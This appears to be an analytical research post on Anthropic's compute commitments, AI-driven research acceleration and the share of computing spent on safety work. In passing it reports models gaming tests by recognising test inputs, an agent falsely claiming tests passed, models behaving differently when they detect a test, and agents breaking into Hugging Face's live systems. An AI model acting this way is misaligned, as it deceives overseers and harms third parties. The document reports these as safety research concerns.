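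Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If it had moved a tenth of its other computing to serving customers and earned the same rate, it would have taken in about $4.4 billion more in the half year. The real gain would have been smaller, since not every customer would have paid the average price and a training run is hard to interrupt. But during a shortage, a company interested only in that half year's sales would have moved some of that computing. Anthropic gave up income to protect research, presumably because it expected better models to earn more later.

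### Commitments of $900 billion

To avoid another shortage, Anthropic has committed to buying or leasing computing capacity. Published totals for these commitments range from about $475 billion to about $900 billion, partly because some leave out leases on chips. The latest and highest total, $900.9 billion, is in the amended S-1 of November 2026 and covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of it is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

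Anthropic can easily afford the first year. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of June, plus the money it raised by going public, total more than $200 billion. Later years will be harder to afford, because the commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, compared with a revenue run-rate of $81 billion in October 2026. To earn $2.08 for each dollar spent on computing, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need sales of more than $240 billion a year, three times that run-rate.

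Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less. Tully calculated in October that it couldn't cancel about 70% of the contracts he counted, worth $441 billion. Many of its customers, however, can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Herrera and Kahn quote the company telling investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Anthropic has started offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, which passes some of the risk to them.

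These obligations give revenue more influence over research in later years, even though the chips they buy make it easier to serve customers and run experiments at the same time. In 2026 Anthropic had plenty of cash and too few chips, so it could reserve chips for research even when customers wanted them. If demand disappoints in 2029, it may have plenty of chips and a bill it struggles to pay. Researchers could use the idle chips, and Anthropic has built software that moves work between different suppliers' chips, but experiments wouldn't bring in money to pay the bill. Managers would have a strong reason to favour work that brings in customers soon.

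Part of the total is more flexible, because either side can end the Colossus agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could drop it if sales fell, and SpaceX could take the chips back if it needed them. The deal is also an example of what a lab might do with spare capacity. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its parent company rented roughly half that amount to a competitor while expanding a neighbouring site, rather than keeping Colossus 1 for its own researchers.

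## Why the product customers buy also speeds up AI research

A lab with plenty of research chips still needs someone to set up the experiments that run on them. The third premise is that the agents customers buy can also do this work. That depends on how much of AI research resembles ordinary programming and how much faster the whole job goes once an agent takes over that part.

### Which steps of a research project an agent can do

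Suppose a team wants to know whether a model learns arithmetic better if it sees easy problems before hard ones. Someone has to decide that the question is worth a week's work, design a fair test, write the code, debug it and interpret the result.

| Step | In the arithmetic project | What Claude could do by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Pick this idea over fifty others | Far behind skilled people |
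| Design the experiment | Train several pairs of small models on the same problems in different orders | Good when people had fixed the goal and the scoring |
| Write the code | Sort the problems and edit the training script | Wrote most of Anthropic's merged code |
| Run and debug | Find out why the job crashed overnight | Often did this alone |
| Interpret the result | Decide whether a two-point gain is real | Improving, but weaker than a researcher on good form |

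Customers pay for help with writing code and getting it to run. An airline whose booking page keeps crashing wants an agent to read the logs, guess at a cause, change one setting and try again. Anthropic describes Claude doing the same kind of work on the company's own systems after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days. Customers buy a lot of this kind of work. Anthropic notes in a study of about 400,000 sessions that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

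Claude is also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so Anthropic warns against expecting a similar gain in real training. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code.

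To test interpretation and judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments in its researchers' Claude Code sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

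Claude lags most at choosing which question to research, which some people consider the most important step. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight, and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents do well. The company also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Choosing well among them becomes more valuable when the work that follows takes little effort, so the two observations are in tension.

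### Why software is easier to train on than judgement

A lab that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts must score every attempt, and it may need thousands of attempts at each kind of task. Software tests provide these scores for almost nothing. If a set of tests takes a minute on an ordinary processor, checking 10,000 attempts takes about 167 processor-hours, which cost perhaps $10. If an expert spent half an hour on each attempt at $150 an hour, the rate OpenAI paid former bankers, the checking would cost $750,000. Tests also give the same result every time, while two experts may disagree.

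Public software projects also supply plenty of material, because they keep records of past bugs, the changes that fixed them and the tests that confirmed the fixes. SWE-bench, a standard measure of coding skill, gives a model a real project and a real bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's change. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. A model can sometimes pass without fixing the bug, by writing code that recognises the test's input, which is one reason to keep the tests hidden.

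The lab can judge the team's decision to spend a week on the order of arithmetic problems only months later, when the method has gone into a large model and the model has either improved or not. By then the lab has made dozens of other changes to the same model, and nobody can check what the team would have found if it had worked on something else. The lab therefore gets one slow, unreliable score for the decision, compared with the 10,000 quick scores it got from the bug report.

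Some research work is also easy for a computer to score. Anyone can time a training program, and CORE-Bench tests whether models can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic's next-step test even lets a computer score a little judgement, because the scoring is done in hindsight, after the session is over. A lab could train on such scores, though a model would still be marking another model's work, and an afternoon's session is much easier to judge than a year-long research programme.

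### How Anthropic measured its own code

Anthropic reported in a June 2026 essay that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It also reported that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The 80% is Claude's share of lines merged into production, the code that runs Anthropic's products and systems. It is probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining 20% includes code that ordinary programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The more careful 80% figure leaves out much of the code that researchers write to try things. A script that trains two small arithmetic models, for example,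 may never reach production.

The eightfold figure is based on merged lines per contributor. Anthropic describes it as the output of the typical engineer, but Kwa (2026) treats it as an average over everyone who merged code in the previous twelve months. An average can rise without most people changing how they work. If ten engineers each merge 100 lines a day and two of them start using groups of agents to merge 3,600 lines a day each, the average rises eightfold while the other eight work as before.

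In March, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company has good reason to suspect that the real gain was somewhat smaller. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, and METR thinks programmers probably do gain time now. Its newer data can't show how much, partly because METR cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part.

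In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". That made AI look less useful, so survey mistakes don't all exaggerate the gain.

### From eight times the code to faster research

If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and coding becomes eight times faster, those 20 hours shrink to 2.5 and the other 20 stay the same. The week's work then takes 22.5 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the work would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into one form of it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

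This calculation assumes that each project needs as much code as before. If that were true, Anthropic's staff would have produced only 1.8 times as much code, but they produced eight times as much. Either they have found ways to get more research out of extra code, for example by running ten variations of an experiment instead of one, or much of the extra code is of little use.

Kwa, who works at METR, explores the more favourable possibility by working backwards from the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift. An uplift of two means that AI helps as much as doubling every researcher's speed at every task. In the simplest version, researchers still spend half their time on coding and produce eight times the code, while the rest of their work doesn't change. Uplift is then the square root of eight, or 2.83.

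How much coding agents speed up AI research might depend on how easily extra code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low for things people need together, such as left and right shoes, and high for things that can replace each other, such as butter and margarine. Nobody knows the value for AI research, so Kwa tried several.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
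|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

At an elasticity of 2, uplift is half the coding speed-up plus a half, or 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 = 2.9. Code output is the square of the speed-up divided by the uplift, which gives about 8, matching Anthropic's figure. Uplift hardly changes from row to row because a larger coding speed-up implies less time spent coding. With a 23-fold speed-up, researchers must have moved most of their time to other work to produce only eight times the code, whereas with a 4.8-fold speed-up they must be coding nearly all day. Kwa notes that the result is this stable only because the observed increase happens to be close to eight.

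The estimate falls if the new code is worth less than the old. If AI speeds up important code much less than trivial code, uplift drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten programmers who could be compared wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code, and uplift of roughly two. Staff may also be writing things nobody needed. Kwa mentions colleagues who built a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks.

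Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but some colleagues at METR disagree. If AI code is 1.8 times as long and a third of what remains after adjusting for length is worthless, useful code has risen about 2.9 times and uplift is only 1.7. Kwa fairly replies that a change in style explains little of the rise since the end of 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, with AI already writing most of it, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. The harder problem is that merged code includes work on products. An engineer who adds a menu to Claude Code raises the company's total without speeding up any experiment.

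Faster researchers also don't make the whole lab faster by the same amount, because experiments need chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has suggested a rough formula:

progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. The staff survey is harder to reconcile with that statement, since a fourfold uplift would make progress 2.1 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that staff were doing four hours' work in each hour.

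### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

These estimates all start from how much people produce, whereas METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

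METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal that a computer or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The models therefore gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the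 later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

The most important doubt about this premise concerns the tests. Labs train models on tasks that are easy to check, and the index consists of such tasks, so a model's score could rise quickly while the model improves slowly at the messy work of deciding what to study. METR acknowledged this, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Lorica (2026) makes a similar point about complex work outside the lab in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but still considers the central finding significant.

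METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models as the cause of the acceleration. Its guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Because speed-ups multiply, 80% of a doubling is about 1.74 times from AI and 1.15 times from everything else. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs that this might change soon, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

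Readers can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed on some points. The public case therefore depends heavily on an index whose result can vary from 1.1 to 2.9, and accepting the doubling means partly trusting METR's judgement of records outsiders can't see.

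One comparison suggests that Anthropic had not exaggerated the speed-up in its public statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it suspected that its estimate was too high. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. A company that wanted to impress investors before a share sale would have been more likely to overstate it.

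The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety rules attach consequences to how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed even the later threshold of "dramatic" acceleration. Three days earlier, Anthropic had stated in a filing that no current model had crossed it.

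### How much of the speed-up comes from chips

METR ruled out training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but most of a lab's research chips run experiments rather than the final training of a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that these chips explain much of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. If agents let researchers set up twice as many experiments, a sensible lab will also buy twice as many chips to run them.

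Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the lab's research chips stay the same, progress rises to 2^0.55, or 1.46 times the old pace. If the lab doubles its research chips and researchers' productivity stays the same, progress rises to 2^0.45, or 1.37 times. Doing both doubles the pace, with researchers contributing 55% of the gain and chips 45%. Applying that split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI attributes 44% to AI itself and 36% to research chips. In multiples, AI made progress about 1.36 times as fast, extra chips 1.28 times and other factors 1.15 times, which multiply to 2.

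The argument holds only if Anthropic added research chips faster than it would have anyway. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By the formula, a fourfold increase in chips alone would multiply the pace by 1.87, which is almost the whole doubling. But spending was already growing quickly during METR's baseline period, and the pace did not come close to doubling every year. Researchers presumably needed more chips each year just to keep improving at the same rate, because they had used up the easier ideas.

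Only growth in computing above the old trend can explain a faster pace, and there is some sign of such growth. Anthropic's spending on computing for purposes other than serving customers grew about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, compared with a longer-run average of about fourfold for all its computing. A quarter more research chips would add about 11% to the pace, less than half the gain that Tadepalli's split implies. The comparison is crude because it compares two kinds of spending and because chip prices rose during 2026. It also can't show how many chips Anthropic would have bought if its agents had been useless.

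The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, since an experiment that an agent writes and a new chip runs depends on both. AI's own share of the speed-up is probably between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%, and even the lower figure means that coding agents have made a real difference to research. The split matters for revenue pull because agents were both customers' favourite product and the lab's research tool, whereas chips had to be bought, and investors supplied most of Anthropic's money in 2026.

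### Whether office automation helps research

Claims processing and bookkeeping overlap much less with AI research than coding does. Comparing an insurance claim with a policy teaches an agent nothing about training models. Some general skills carry over, such as following a long instruction, keeping track of many files and noticing that two numbers don't match. An agent that can turn a folder of sales figures into a slide deck can do the same with a folder of experimental results.

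In Kwa's model, if AI also made the half of a researcher's job that isn't coding 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22, a gain of 14%. The gain is larger if projects need a fixed amount of code, because once coding takes only a few hours, small time savings on other work matter more. The researcher with a 40-hour week would then spend 2.5 hours on coding and 15.4 on everything else, and would work 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.8.

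But office agents would have to speed up the right hours. Suppose the 20 hours consist of eight in meetings and messages, six writing up results and six deciding what to try next. An agent that halved the time spent on meetings, messages and writing would save seven hours, but it wouldn't shorten the six spent choosing the next experiment, work that has few customers and no quick test. Office automation probably helps research mostly by paying for chips, as sales of any other product would. The carry-over that the third premise needs comes from coding agents.

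### Staff use newer models than customers can buy

Anthropic's researchers sometimes use models that customers can't buy yet. The company's charts mark the date its staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's later release. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that labs have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and can run them with vastly more computing power than an ordinary customer would pay for.

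As Mowshowitz describes the data, someone counting only public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate of improvement as before. Adding the latest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Because of this lag, customers who judge by the models they can buy will tend to notice an acceleration late.

A lag of a few months between internal and public models does little to weaken the third premise, because both come from the same line of development and improve at the same skills. It would matter more if a lab kept its best research agent to itself for a year or more. Customers' payments would still help fund that agent, but the products they bought would no longer be a good guide to its abilities. Outsiders would then learn less about the lab's research from sales figures and usage studies, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the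 pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how much research AI leads, would become more important.

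## Where automated research effort goes

A lab's agents can run safety experiments as well as capability experiments, so the fourth premise depends on what the lab uses them for. The best evidence is three measurements of its own research that Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. They cover how much of the work Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had called on the leading labs to slow down together, and *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the measurements as a way to put that plan into practice. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if the labs reach an agreement.

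### How much of the research Claude leads

The first measurement uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that resembles the one for self-driving cars. The levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works entirely on its own | 0% |
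| AL4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL3 | Collaborates with a person | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, and limited help above that | Under 10% |

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the measurements, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July to list about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It sorted these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

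The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much Claude improved, because the scale has sharp cutoffs between levels. If a researcher had to correct Claude's plan once in most tasks in February, those tasks would count as collaboration. A slight improvement in Claude's plans that made the corrections unnecessary would then move many of them to AL4 at about the same time.

When Claude is the judge, it could also give itself too much credit, because it relies on written records. These show in detail what an agent did but may leave out a conversation over lunch in which two researchers settled the design of an experiment. Park (2026) notes in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, that an outside check would require several labs to share a method and a third party or another company's model to test the judge.

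Even a perfectly accurate index of who does the work wouldn't settle the fourth premise, because it wouldn't show what the work is for. If a quarter of a lab's tasks were safety tasks, the lab could reach 26% by letting Claude lead nearly all of them and few others, or by letting it lead only capability tasks.

The second measurement, of oversight, also gives little information about what the agents are used for, but it shows how many there are to direct. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. In August an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

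### Safety's share of the computing power

From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. The company tracks computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research.

Six percent is a large amount of money. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion, or $250 million a week, in the first half of 2026 on computing for purposes other than serving customers. If all of that was research and the July week was typical, safety research received about $15 million of computing a week.

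The 6% figure is a poor guide to how much Anthropic cares about safety. The company calls it a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety. It also excludes the computing power used by safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Safety research also tends to depend more on staff than on chips. Reading transcripts for signs that a model is misleading its users takes very little computing power, while the final training of a new model can occupy many chips for weeks. If a lab has 400 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and each capability researcher uses four times as many chips as each safety researcher, safety has a fifth of the staff but about 6% of the computing power. Anthropic makes the general point itself, but its measurements don't include a count of researchers by purpose.

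A single week can also be unusual. If one final training run took a third of Anthropic's research chips that week, safety's share of the rest would have been 9%. A training run lasting several months would lower safety's share throughout, even if no manager had decided to cut safety research. Monthly figures would help, especially if they went back to 2024, before Claude Code was on sale.

### Two accounts of the 12%

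Anthropic's figures for the same week include another share, about 12%, but published accounts differ on what it measures. IT之家 and Park report that safety research used 12% of the computing power spent on AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing power.

On EconoTimes' reading, the two figures don't show how much of the AI-driven research was on safety, so they don't show whether Anthropic's agents favour capability work. Safety could have made up none of the AI-driven research, or as much as half if agents did all the safety work. If safety received the same 6% of AI-driven research as of everything else, AI-driven safety research used 0.72% of Anthropic's research computing power.

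IT之家 and Park are more likely to be right, because they agree with each other and describe the method in far more detail than EconoTimes' short article. Park lists the 12% next to the 6% as computing power that went to safety research.

If so, 88% of the computing power for AI-led research went to work that Anthropic didn't count as safety research. That supports the fourth premise for this lab and week, although some of that work also served safety. For safety to reach half of the total, about 43% of the work in the 88% would have to be mixed work that deserved to count as safety.

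The same numbers are awkward for anyone who thinks automation itself pushes research away from safety. Safety's share was twice as high in AI-led research as in research overall, so it must have been below 6% in the rest. If AI-led research used 26% of the computing power, the same as its share of the work, safety's share of the rest was about 4%. (It can't have used much more than half, because the safety part alone would then have exceeded the total for safety research.)

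Anthropic's agents may be used disproportionately for safety research because safety teams are keen to use them. The largest training runs could also explain the pattern. People probably still direct those runs closely because mistakes are very expensive, and each run would add a huge amount of computing to the human-led capability total. Agents' work would then seem weighted toward safety only because nobody yet trusts them with the most expensive capability work. As that changes, safety's share of AI-led research could fall even if every safety project continued.

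The result also depends on how a lab counts an agent's work. An agent might use $50 of tokens to design an experiment that then uses $5,000 of chip time. If only the tokens count as AI-led, the category leaves out 99% of the total cost.

### Reliability work and the line between the two kinds of research

The analysis so far depends on a distinction between safety and capability research, but the field has not agreed on where to draw it. Work on reliability, which customers pay for, is the hardest to classify. Suppose, for example, that a bank's coding agent sometimes reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The bank complains, and the lab spends a month training the model to report its work honestly.

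A lab could classify that month's work by its purpose, which was to keep a customer. If it classified the work by effect, it would have to count it as both safety and capabilities work. The model has become more honest, which is a central aim of safety research, and the bank can now give it longer jobs without supervision, which makes it more capable in practice. Classifying the work by team would make the answer depend on the company's organisation chart.

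The choice of how to count mixed work can affect a lab's reported safety share more than any real change in effort. For example, a lab might spend 6% of its research computing power on work that only improves safety, 20% on mixed work such as the bank's problem, and 74% on work that only improves capability. Its safety share would be 6% under Anthropic's rule, 26% if all mixed work counted as safety, and 16% if mixed work were split evenly. Two labs doing identical research could therefore publish very different figures.

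Commercial pressure to make agents reliable could also benefit safety. A company that sells agents to banks and hospitals loses business when the agents invent facts or delete files, so it has a financial reason to prevent this. In that sense, coding revenue may have paid for a good deal of safety work that the 6% leaves out.

But customers only pay to fix problems they notice. The bank will find out fairly quickly that the tests never ran. It is much less likely to notice that a model behaves well when it detects signs of a test and differently when it doesn't, and the lab wouldn't lose the contract over it. Research on that kind of problem needs funding from someone other than the customer. Anthropic's narrow definition is useful because sales are least likely to fund work that improves only safety.

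### Nine agents on a safety problem

Agents have already done well on research of this narrower kind. In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic had nine agents study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, posted their findings to a shared forum and built on each other's results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked on the problem for a week.

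Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a strong model trained on correct answers would reach 80%. The performance gap in this kind of research is the 20 points between them. If the strong model is trained only on the weak model's flawed answers, recovering 23% of the gap means it reaches 64.6%, and recovering 97% means it reaches 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. That is about ten times as many hours as two people work in a normal week, so the comparison shows that a lab can buy a lot of this research cheaply, but not that an agent is better than a researcher hour for hour. The estimated $15 million a week that Anthropic spends on computing for safety research would pay for more than 800 such projects.

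The problem suited agents unusually well because every idea could be scored. An agent can then try hundreds of small variations that a person would find tedious to test. But it may also find a method that works on the test and fails on a larger model or a different kind of question, so 97% on one problem is weak evidence that the agents have solved the supervision of stronger models in general.

### Whether the same agents help safety research as much

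The experiment supports the optimistic view that tools built for paying customers also speed up safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes this argument for the company's own plans. It describes automated research as a possible way to solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI, since an automated researcher can also work on safety.

Safety research might gain more than capability research because it depends less on chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, which uses a labour exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same. If the exponent for safety research were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same uplift would make progress 2.3 times as fast.

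The pessimistic view starts from the fact that agents are good at work a computer can score. Many capability questions can be scored this way, but some of the most important safety questions can't. For example, no simple test can establish that a model would behave well in a situation it has never met, or that it isn't hiding something from its testers. If agents speed up the measurable work in each field, and capability research has more of it, capability research will pull ahead.

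Trust is another problem. If an agent claims it made a program faster, a researcher can time the program. But if it reports that a new model is honest, the researcher has to wonder whether the agent itself is honest, especially if the same training process produced both. People have to check the work, and their time is already scarce.

Agents that speed up safety and capability research equally could also widen the absolute gap between them. Suppose a lab does 6 units of safety research and 94 units of capability research a month, and agents double both. Safety's share is still 6%, but the gap grows from 88 units to 176. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much safety research each capability advance requires. Safety research keeps pace if every advance requires the same amount, but it falls behind if more powerful models are harder to understand and supervise and therefore require more.

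There is no good measurement to decide between these views. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most existing data on research automation comes from capability benchmarks, which may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose collecting other evidence, including how AI companies' research spending shifts from labour to capital. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but there is no comparable estimate for safety research.

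### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

A lab can also decide the split in advance, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it promised a fifth of its computing power over the next four years to a team meant to automate alignment research. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it bought later. According to the figures behind Epoch AI's estimate, the power drawn by OpenAI's data centres grew more than ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the 2025 amount. OpenAI might have meant to include chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the figure, but it never published a calculation. It also didn't make clear whether the team would get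 the full 20% every year or a quarter of it each year.

The team appears to have received much less than this. After leaving in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never met the commitment and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These accounts come mostly from people who had left or were unhappy, but OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

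The episode is a reason to be cautious about labs' pledges, but it also complicates the argument that coding revenue shapes their priorities. OpenAI released its Codex agent in the spring of 2025, about a year after the team dissolved, so if product work did push safety research aside, the product was mainly ChatGPT. The pressure to favour capability over safety therefore existed before OpenAI earned anything from coding agents, and a lab that sold only chat subscriptions might allocate its research agents in much the same way.

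While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in the summer of 2026, a group of agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep training, so the pause shows that a serious incident can override that reason for a time.

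### What other labs have published

OpenAI released its own data on automated research on 6 September 2026, eleven days before Anthropic. It said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition provides a test, which the goal lacked when Altman set it in 2025, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and did the measuring.

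OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. People still set priorities and judged results.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, using a framework from Epoch AI. Safety and capability projects both go through all six phases, which include choosing a direction and designing an approach. An agent that spends a day making a model cheaper to run adds as much to the total as one that spends a day testing whether the model deceives people. The figures are therefore good evidence that research is being automated, but they don't show what the research is for.

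More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have published the pretraining loss of their models, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shared the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, in response to OpenAI's. Loss helps show how strong a model is, but a lab could reach the same loss with a safety share of 1% or 30%.

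Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI appear not to have published comparable breakdowns. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind covers all the chips the lab uses, whatever their purpose. There is little direct evidence for or against the fourth premise at these companies.

Outsiders have tried to infer how labs divide their research by counting what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a strong downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's public output, and suggests that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI by their output today might rank them equally. The post also cautions that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may simply be publishing more. If Anthropic published 20 safety papers a year throughout but went from 20 product and capability posts to 80, the safety share would fall from 50% to 20% with no cut in safety research. Labs also have commercial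 reasons to keep their best capability results secret, which raises the safety share of what they publish.

### Logging computing power by purpose

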